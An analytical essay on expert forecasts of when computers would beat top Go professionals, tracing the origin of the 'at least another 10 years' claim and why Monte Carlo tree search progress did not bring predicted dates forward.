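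| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | Go programmer | winning without a handicap | 2024 | 2015 | 9 late |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom | philosopher | champion | 2024 | 2016 | 8 late |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling | AI researcher, poker programs | better than any human | by 2020 | 2016 | met, 4 to spare |
| 2015 | Poll on Life in 19x19, median | Go players | 9 dan, probably professional | 2025 | 2016 | 9 late |

Bob Myers's forecast for the 22nd century is missing because it applied only to chess-style search, which AlphaGo did not use. Statements that something would not happen before a certain year, such as Levy's for 1994, are also missing.

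The forecast dates for beating the best players range from 2015 to 2097. Of the 19 forecasts that give a year, 13 were too late, five were deadlines that programs met, and only Yamashita's was too early. The median forecast was eight years late, counting deadlines as dates and using the lowest figure for entries that say "at least". The price on the Foresight Exchange was a probability, so one can score it by its squared distance from the outcome. It scores 0.16, where lower is better and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

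Eight of the forecasts were for "about ten years" or "within ten years", and their accuracy depends almost entirely on when they were made. Hsu's ten-year forecast, made in 2007, was right with one year to spare, while Coulom's, made in 2014, was nine years too late. Relative to the actual wait, Coulom's forecast was worse than Hut's, which is surprising given how much more Coulom knew. Hut forecast a hundred years and it took less than 19, so his estimate was about five times the actual wait. Coulom's ten years were more than six times the actual wait of about a year and a half. By the same measure, the 2015 forum poll was off by a factor of about 13.

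People who wrote Go programs, or ran the server on which the programs competed, did not clearly do better than everyone else. Their six forecasts, if Cook's survey counts as one, were too late by a median of six years. For the other twelve forecasts by people whose expertise is known, the median was seven years. Hut, a non-specialist, made by far the largest error, but two specialists, Müller and Dailey, missed by more than Bostrom, who was also a non-specialist. The best forecasts came from both groups.

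This sample is too small and uneven for ranking the experts. Most of the forecasts survive because somebody found them worth quoting, which favours the striking ones. Three are known from accounts written in 2016. Levy recalled his own, and Miles Brundage reported Yamashita's and Bowling's while looking for less pessimistic forecasts. The medians also don't show how widely the answers varied. In Cook's survey, the earliest and latest were five centuries apart.

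Nearly all of the errors depend on when DeepMind succeeded, so they are not independent. If AlphaGo had arrived five years later, most of these forecasts would have been five years more accurate, and Yamashita's would have been six years early. It is fair to conclude that most people on record expected a longer wait and very few expected a shorter one.

### Where "at least another 10 years" came from

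When Google announced the win over Fan Hui, Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo*, a post on the company's research blog, that "Experts predicted it would be at least another 10 years" before a computer beat one of the elite professionals. They did not name the experts. In the Nature paper, Silver and colleagues make a similar statement about beating any professional in an even game, and cite an article by Schaeffer from 2000, a survey of computer Go by Müller from 2002, and Alan Levinovitz's article in Wired from 2014.

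The two older works are poor evidence of what experts thought in 2015 because they date from the period of hand-coded programs. Someone who said "at least a decade" in 2002 would have been right, since that decade ended in 2012. Müller actually thought it would take many decades, which was much more pessimistic. Schaeffer cited him for this view in 2001, so the two sources may largely reflect one person's opinion.

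Schaeffer, one of the experts behind the claim, had also changed his mind at least 18 months before Google's announcement. The online version of *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, his July 2014 IEEE Spectrum article with Müller and Kishimoto, ends with a note that he now found it plausible that a computer would soon beat the best players. "Ten years ago, I thought that wouldn't happen in my lifetime," he said.

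The remaining source is the Wired article, where "at least" fits Levinovitz's own view better than Coulom's. The claim therefore rests on two outdated opinions, one reluctant guess by a Go programmer and a journalist's comment on it.

The claim had some basis, though. Toby Manning, treasurer of the British Go Association and referee of AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui, told Nature that Go players expected computers to reach professional level but that "the feeling was it was going to take another 10 years or so". Manning had expected Fan to win. He was speaking after the result, when people may exaggerate how surprised they were, but the 2015 forum poll, whose voters did not know about AlphaGo, had a median forecast of 2025.

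AI researchers gave similar accounts in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016). Francesca Rossi of IBM said that they "did not expect this to happen so soon", and Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that many experts had not expected it in the next decade. Conn wrote that most AI researchers had expected to wait "close to a decade", and attributed this expectation to the enormous number of possible games, but cited no survey.

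Brundage objected in early 2016 that nobody had rigorously tried to find out what experts thought. He called the claims of a long wait "arguably based on cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls". He and others had said publicly, well before the announcement, that Coulom was too pessimistic. At a conference in 2015, he had asked Michael Bowling how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, answered five years at most. Brundage also cited Alex Champandard's report of a gathering about a year earlier, where experts on game AI generally agreed that Google or another company could speed up progress with a concerted effort.

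Brundage was right that opinion was divided and that Google had no proper survey to cite. But his own examples are just as selective and do not show that short forecasts were common. Five of the table's six forecasts from 2012 to 2015 imply a wait of roughly ten years or more, and only Bowling's is shorter. It would have been accurate to write that many people who followed the subject expected to wait about ten more years. "Experts predicted" implies an agreement that nobody had measured, and "at least" presents a typical guess as a minimum.

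Others changed the claim further. Le Roux (2016) wrote in *Game over?*, a news report from the day of the announcement, that people had thought such a win was "about a decade off", but did not say who. One headline that year attributed Hut's forecast of a hundred years to "AI experts", although he was an astrophysicist. Hut himself acknowledged the error when George Johnson asked him about it for the 2016 article that the Deccan Herald reprinted: "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction."

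People may also have misremembered the forecasts for the match with Lee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, later recalled that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo only a 20% chance of winning. Others looked up the figures of 64% and 65% and told him he was wrong. He replied that those figures came from sites open to anyone and that he had meant superforecasters in particular. He may be right, but his claim is hard to check.

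### The claim in 2026

Ten years later, the claim is still used, usually about a harder achievement than the one in the Nature paper. In March 2026, Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo had beaten a world champion "a decade before many experts thought possible". The word "many" makes this defensible. Google DeepMind's page about the program, *AlphaGo*, omits that word and reads "a decade before experts thought possible".

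These versions also present a forecast as a measured result. If experts in 2014 expected a win in 2024, AlphaGo won eight or nine years early. But it won only a year before Hsu's deadline and a year after Yamashita's date, so whether it was "a decade early" depends on the forecast.

Writers outside the company mostly repeat the stronger form. In November 2026, 吳 wrote that academics had generally predicted it would take at least ten more years to beat the top professionals. Plaat also repeats it, but he has a better reason than most to emphasise the surprise, because programs had been stuck at strong amateur level for years. This is true and helps explain the surprise, but it isn't evidence of how many experts gave a date.

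Some people use the date of AlphaGo's win to forecast progress in other subjects. According to the mathematical survey *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the AI researcher Christian Szegedy predicted in 2020 that computers would overtake people at proving theorems by 2030, because they had done so at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. Mathematicians took this for a joke because it was based on only two data points, but the survey now calls the date conservative. Szegedy's forecast was a good one, though two points would have fitted many other dates equally well.

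There is better evidence than the Go record that experts underestimate AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran in 2021. Professional forecasters predicted how well AI would do on two difficult tests, and the actual score on one of them, 50.3%, was in the far tail of their predictions. Forecasters underestimated progress again in his contest for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it by even more. Steinhardt fixed the questions and collected the probabilities in advance, so nobody could select the worst forecasts afterwards.

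*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a pattern similar to the repeated forecasts of "ten years" in Go. Experts have tended to predict that human-level AI is 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they are asked. The median forecast in a 2023 survey was 2047, which was 13 years sooner than the median a year earlier but still about two decades away. The review leaves open whether experts had really stopped following this pattern.

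## Why progress with Monte Carlo tree search did not bring the dates forward

From 2007 to 2015 the best Go programs improved from 2 kyu to 5 or 6 dan, yet people kept predicting that a win over the top players was about ten years away. The table compares some of these forecasts with how far programs still had to improve at the time, on Wedd's scale.

| Year | Forecaster | Wait | Stones below a professional 9 dan | Stones a year needed |
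|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | within ten years | 10 | at least 1 |
| 2008 | Bob Hearn's intuition | ten years | 9 | 0.9 |
| 2011 | a user of Life in 19x19 | maybe ten years | 4 | 0.4 |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | maybe ten years | 3½ | 0.35 |
| 2015 | median of the forum poll | ten years | 3½ | 0.35 |

In 2007 and 2008, a ten-year forecast implied that programs would gain about a stone a year, which was close to their long-run average. By 2014, it implied only about a third of that rate. So forecasters had come to expect the last few stones to take much longer than the earlier ones, even though their estimate was still ten years.

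Some dates did come forward. Forecasts of several decades were common among specialists until 2008 and rare after 2011. Jonathan Schaeffer and the forum user Magicwand both stopped saying that it would not happen in their lifetimes. But judging by David Levy's account in HuffPost UK, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) did not change his date of 2035.

The ten-year forecasts in the table also came from different people, so they don't show anyone repeatedly postponing the same prediction. But ten years was a common estimate. It also appears in *Human vs Machine*, a CNRS News article published just before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, in which Olivier Teytaud of the MoGo team and another expert gave predictions. According to the article, the world of artificial intelligence had not expected such progress "for another ten years or so".

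### The price of a stone

Programs could improve steadily and still be decades from professional level if each stone of improvement took enough extra computation. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, Hearn calculated that a stone took four times the computation, or four years of Moore's law, and that a program would therefore draw level with a professional in 32 years.

Later measurements made the price look even higher. Couëtoux and colleagues reported in 2013 how often MoGo beat a copy of itself that ran half as many playouts. The last column below converts their results for the full board into stones, at 230 Elo points each:

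| Playouts for the weaker copy | Wins for the copy with twice as many | Gain in stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 1.7 |
| 4,000 | 84.5% | 1.3 |
| 16,000 | 80.2% | 1.1 |
| 256,000 | 58.5% | 0.26 |

At the bottom of the table, a doubling is worth only about a quarter of a stone. The same chapter put the best programs about four stones below the top professionals at the end of 2013. Closing that gap with faster computers alone would have taken about 15 doublings, or 31 years. This is almost exactly Hearn's figure, although the gap was half as large as his, because each remaining stone would have taken nearly twice as long to gain.

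These measurements come from one program, MoGo, playing itself, and it was no longer among the strongest. A program with better playouts might have gained more from each doubling.

The best reply to the argument is that programs had not needed this much extra computation to improve. MoGo had 800 processor cores when it beat Kim Myungwan with nine stones in 2008. Zen had 22 when it beat Masaki Takemiya with four in 2012, according to computer-go.info. By Wedd's rules, Zen's performance was 5½ stones better than MoGo's, which by Hearn's rule should have taken about 2,000 times as much computation. Takemiya was past his best, but even if that accounts for two of the stones, the rule still implies 128 times as much computation, and Zen had less than 3% as many cores as MoGo.

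By March 2012, a forecaster could therefore see that better software had made up nearly all of the difference. Anyone who still based a forecast on the cost of computation after that needed a reason to think the software would stop improving. Hearn, the only person known to have published this calculation in full, had doubted the result.

### Four stones from 2012 to 2015

Software did seem to stop improving soon afterwards. In February 2009, MoGo beat Chou Chun-hsun, a professional 9 dan, with a seven-stone handicap. Three years later, Zen beat Takemiya with only four stones, so programs had gained about a stone a year. No program then beat a professional 9 dan with a three-stone handicap until March 2016, when Zen beat Koichi Kobayashi.

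Programs did not get visibly better at winning with a four-stone handicap, either. The table below counts every full-board game in computer-go.info's list where Zen, Crazy Stone or DolBaram received that handicap against a professional of any grade. It omits an event in July 2013 because the list does not show which program played which game.

| Year | Programs' wins | Programs' losses |
|---|---|---|
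| 2012 | 6 | 2 |
| 2013 | 1 | 1 |
| 2014 | 1 | 1 |
| 2015 | 2 | 5 |

The results are very hard to reconcile with a gain of one stone a year. At that rate, programs that could win half of their four-stone games in 2012 would have been three stones stronger by 2015, and should have won about 98% of games at the same handicap. But there are too few games here to conclude that programs got worse, and the professionals of 2015 may have been stronger or better prepared.

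The ratings look slightly better. Zen had reached 5 dan in slow games on KGS in January 2012, and Couëtoux and colleagues reported that a version of it held a stable 6 dan on 24 November 2013. That is a gain of at most one grade in nearly two years. A KGS 5 dan doubted even this in phillip1882's forum thread of 2015, writing that programs might be 6 dan in very fast games but that Zen's slower account was only 3 dan. That account may have been running on a weaker computer, which could explain its low rating.

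How much should a forecaster in the spring of 2014 have reduced the expected rate? The programs were 3½ stones short of a 9 dan, and the date depended heavily on which years one used:

- At Grace's long-run average of one stone a year, they would get there in late 2017.
- At the average since February 2009, about 0.6 stones a year, they would get there in early 2020.
- At the rate of the previous two years, they would never get there.

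Some reduction in the expected rate of progress was reasonable. Coulom's forecast of ten years required a larger reduction than the whole period since 2009 supported, though a much smaller one than the last two years alone would have implied. The standstill of 2000 to 2006 had ended in a sudden jump, which counted against any large reduction, but a single case was weak evidence that the next standstill would end the same way.

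The Go professional O Meien and Schaeffer and colleagues, among others, wrote about the slowdown at the time, so this explanation does not depend on hindsight. Miles Brundage, who thought Coulom too pessimistic, accepted in 2016 that the slowdown would probably have led Hiroshi Yamashita to change his forecast of 2015 if he had redone it. None of them used the slowdown to calculate a later date, and Schaeffer became more optimistic despite it.

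### What random games get wrong

Programmers also knew of specific weaknesses that seemed likely to keep programs below professional level. Most of these weaknesses arise in positions with a definite answer that random playouts rarely reach.

Suppose White has a group that lives only if White answers five threats in a row, each with the one correct reply. A professional works out the replies and treats the group as safe. In the playouts, White plays each correct reply half the time. The chance of playing all five is (½)⁵, or 1 in 32, so the group dies in 97% of playouts in which Black makes all five threats, and the program rates it as almost certainly lost.

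Running more playouts makes this estimate more precise but does not correct it. The group's true survival rate is 100%, but the program estimates 3.1% ± 0.2 percentage points from 10,000 playouts and 3.1% ± 0.02 percentage points from a million.

The search tree can correct this error because it records which replies worked. Once the tree contains the first two threats and their replies, the playouts only have to find the other three replies, and the group survives in 1 playout out of 8. Once the tree contains all ten moves of the line, the program evaluates the group as safe. This works best for a fight that is happening now. If the threats will only come much later, both players have a couple of hundred other moves to consider first, and the tree is unlikely to reach the fight. Couëtoux and colleagues called avoiding moves with such bad long-term effects "a major open problem".

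Better playouts help too. If the simulated White finds each reply 90% of the time, the group survives in 59% of playouts. But if White has two such groups and must save both to win, both survive in only 35% of playouts, so the program evaluates a won position as losing. Correcting this by search requires reading lines 20 moves deep, and Black can mix the two series of threats in 252 different orders.

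Shih-Chieh Huang and Martin Müller built a set of test problems around two safe groups and seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other, and ran most of the leading programs of 2013 on them. Couëtoux and colleagues report that very few programs had enough knowledge in their playouts to do well, although each local fight was simple.

The race to capture was hard for a similar reason. If two groups each have eight empty points beside them and nothing else matters, each player can fill the opponent's points in 40,320 different orders. That makes about 1.6 billion equivalent ways to play out a race that a person settles by counting. As a result, no MCTS program of 2013 could reliably tell a race in which it had to move immediately from one it had already won, where another move would be a waste.

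According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, Monte Carlo tree search works best when the average result of the playouts is a reasonable guide to a position's true value at every stage of the search. That condition held often enough for programs to become very strong, but a professional could look for positions where it failed.

Programmers had noticed this unevenness early. In the 2007 discussion that Shriver started, David Fotland observed that MoGo grabbed territory and left weaknesses that human players could exploit with deep tactics. Another member of the list, Alain Baeckeroot, thought MoGo opened like a 10 kyu and finished like a strong dan player, so to beat it he had to be far ahead before the endgame.

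These flaws explain why more processors might not have been enough, as Couëtoux and colleagues argued. They are less useful for predicting a date, because programs gained nine or ten grades despite having them. Some programmers were also repairing the flaws by adding Go knowledge to the playouts, as Zen's author had done. None of the dated forecasts in the record mentions capturing races or safe groups. Such problems probably made Coulom and other programmers cautious, since they dealt with them every day, but this is an inference.

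### Whether the last stones were different

Many players thought the gap between a strong amateur and a top professional was different in kind from the gaps programs had already closed. In the 2007 discussion, Steve Uurtamo suggested watching a game between 7 dans on KGS and reading the comments of the 1 dans, who had little idea what was going on. He placed professionals "yet another magnitude or two" further away.

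Don Dailey replied that people romanticised professional play. As he improved at chess, many moves that had looked like magic became simple once he understood a little more. A strong player knows a lot of these things, he said, and together they look superhuman to a weaker player.

The same disagreement continued after programs reached the high dan grades. In yoyoma's 2014 thread, during a discussion of how to explain a four-stone handicap to outsiders, one member mentioned a popular saying that a top professional would need four stones to beat God. If so, the best programs were about as far below the professionals as the professionals were below perfect play. In 2015 a poster in phillip1882's thread wrote that getting from amateur 6 dan to professional 9 dan "isn't going to be a matter of incremental improvement".

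Pippen, a KGS 2 dan, gave a more specific reason in the same thread. Handicap stones change the structure of a game, as removing two pawns would in chess, so Pippen thought that results with two or more stones were a poor guide to even games, and that forecasts would become interesting once a program beat a professional with a single stone. This was a fair concern, but Franz-Josef Dickhut's even games against Crazy Stone and Zen had agreed quite well with the four-stone results, so the handicap games had not been badly misleading, at least up to about 5 dan.

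The results of 2016 count strongly against a general barrier near the top. Zen beat Kobayashi with three stones in March, then won with two stones against Yoko Takemiya, a professional 6 dan, in June and Cho Hye-yeon, a professional 9 dan, in July. Later that year it won one of three even games against Cho Chikun, who had beaten Crazy Stone in March 2015 while giving it three stones. Cho Chikun was no longer at his peak, so Zen was not yet level with the best players. Even so, it had gained most of the last four stones in about a year, far faster than the average of one stone a year.

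By then Zen had neural networks, as AlphaGo did. The last handicap stones might still have been very hard to eliminate with playouts alone. Nobody knows, because the leading programmers switched to networks. But forecasters were predicting when a machine would win, and they had no good reason to assume that it would use the methods of 2014.

### Giving a successor method too little weight

Most forecasters extrapolated from the current method and left little room for a better one. Many Go programmers had lived through the arrival of MCTS and seen how quickly a new method could change computer Go. They had also seen how long a good idea could be neglected. According to Plaat, other researchers treated Bernd Brügmann's random playouts as a curiosity for ten years, until Bruno Bouzy and a colleague, Helmstetter, tried them again in 2003. That was three years before MCTS, and they found that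 a program could play somewhat reasonable moves this way.

By 2014, programmers had given up on evaluation functions for good reasons, and Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the best solution was to "skip the evaluation process entirely". A few people disagreed. *A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go* (2011) argued that scoring positions directly could extend MCTS, partly because MoGo's games against people had exposed the typical weaknesses of playouts. The paper also acknowledged that, after such tremendous progress with MCTS, there had to be good reasons to start work on an evaluation function. AlphaGo later used its value network to score positions directly.

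The published evidence on learning from self-play was also discouraging. MoGo had once gained strength on the small board by using estimates learned from self-play, but Couëtoux and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had reproduced such results and that MoGo no longer used the estimates. Readers of that chapter had some reason to expect less from the approach, which Silver and his colleagues later used in AlphaGo.

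Dailey expected the winning technique to be new, and several users in the 2015 thread wrote that a breakthrough could bring the date forward, but they still gave late dates. Pippen's earliest date was 2030, even assuming a breakthrough soon. Forecasters may therefore have underestimated how fast programs would improve after a breakthrough, as well as how likely one was.

A forecaster could coherently say "ten years" every time. Suppose that winning requires a new idea, and that there is a 7% chance that somebody finds it in any given year. The chance of finding it within ten years is then about even, whether counted from 2007 or from 2014. Under this model, a forecaster should not bring the date forward just because time has passed without a breakthrough.

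The defence is weaker than it looks, because the necessary breakthrough had become smaller. In 2007 a new idea would have had to add ten stones to the strength of the best programs. In 2014, 3½ stones would have been enough to reach the level of a 9 dan. That was little more than a third of what MCTS and its refinements had added in five years. Smaller ideas are presumably easier to find, so the estimated yearly chance of a breakthrough should have gone up. The neural networks of December 2014 were a good reason to raise it again.

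Forecasters also lacked information about companies' unpublished work. computer-go.info dates the large investments by companies to early 2016 "and probably earlier but privately". DeepMind had not yet published its work on the value network when the 2015 forum poll closed, so voters could not have taken it into account. At most, they could have allowed for the possibility that some company was working on the problem in secret.

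A large company's computers did not guarantee a win. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015), the paper on Facebook's DarkForest, reports that a version with 64 GPUs came third in a KGS tournament in January, behind Zen and DolBaram. DarkForest had a good network for choosing moves, but it still relied on playouts to judge positions, and like other MCTS programs it played bad moves when it was losing. Zen had a corporate sponsor, the Japanese company Dwango, by the time it played an even game against Cho Chikun, but it ran on only 44 processor cores and four graphics cards. Google's hardware probably brought the result forward mainly by making training and experiments faster.

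The claim that forecasters gave too little weight to a successor to Monte Carlo tree search is mostly an inference from the dates they predicted. Few of them wrote down how likely they thought a new method was, so it is impossible to tell whether they thought one was unlikely or did not consider the possibility.

### Caution learned from chess

Early forecasts for computer chess had been notoriously optimistic, and some people may have pushed their Go dates back to avoid the same mistake. Ken Thompson clearly had this in mind when he warned the audience in San Francisco in 2012. Levy had also won a bet he made against optimists in 1968, although the reasons he gave for his 2035 date were about Go.

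The history of chess did not make everyone cautious, however. Hsu knew how far off Herbert Simon's ten-year forecast for chess had been, but still predicted ten years for Go. Dailey drew almost the opposite lesson from chess, and thought it was superstition to believe that faster computers would soon stop helping. In 2007 he told Uurtamo that there was "no wall around the corner" in Go either, though he still expected a long wait.

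Chess had also produced a forecasting method that worked well, the kind of extrapolation that Yamashita later used for Go. People who remembered only Simon's mistake overlooked that success. Of the forecasters here, only Thompson openly cited the failures in chess as a reason for pessimism about Go, so those failures explain few of the dates.

### How much each reason explains

Coulom's forecast, the most quoted of the ten-year forecasts, came with no reasons, so any explanation of it has to be inferred. If programs had kept gaining one stone a year from the spring of 2014, their long-run average, they would have drawn level with a 9 dan in late 2017. Coulom's date was 2024, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, about eight years earlier. About six and a half of those years come from expecting progress to be slower than average, and the remaining year and a half comes from AlphaGo's being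 ahead of the average. If the best players were a stone stronger than an ordinary 9 dan, the split is five and a half years and two and a half.

The long-run average rate of progress made some allowance for new methods, since it included both the standstill before 2006 and the jump after it. A forecaster who replaced it with the slow progress of 2012 to 2014 was in effect assuming that nothing like MCTS would come along in the next decade. Relying on the slowdown and overlooking a successor to MCTS were therefore largely the same mistake. The slowdown was real and documented, but such a forecaster mistook the slowing progress of one method for the normal rate of progress in Go.

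The flaws in playouts and the belief that the last stones were special made this mistake more tempting, because both led people to expect the slowdown to last. The flaws were a good reason to doubt that MCTS alone could close the remaining gap. The belief about the last stones had weaker support because it came mainly from how hard people found them.

The cost of computation probably affected forecasts least after 2012. Forecasters who expected progress from faster processors alone should have predicted a wait of about 30 years. Coulom, Bostrom and the median voter in the 2015 poll all predicted about ten, so they presumably expected software to keep improving, but much more slowly than its past average.
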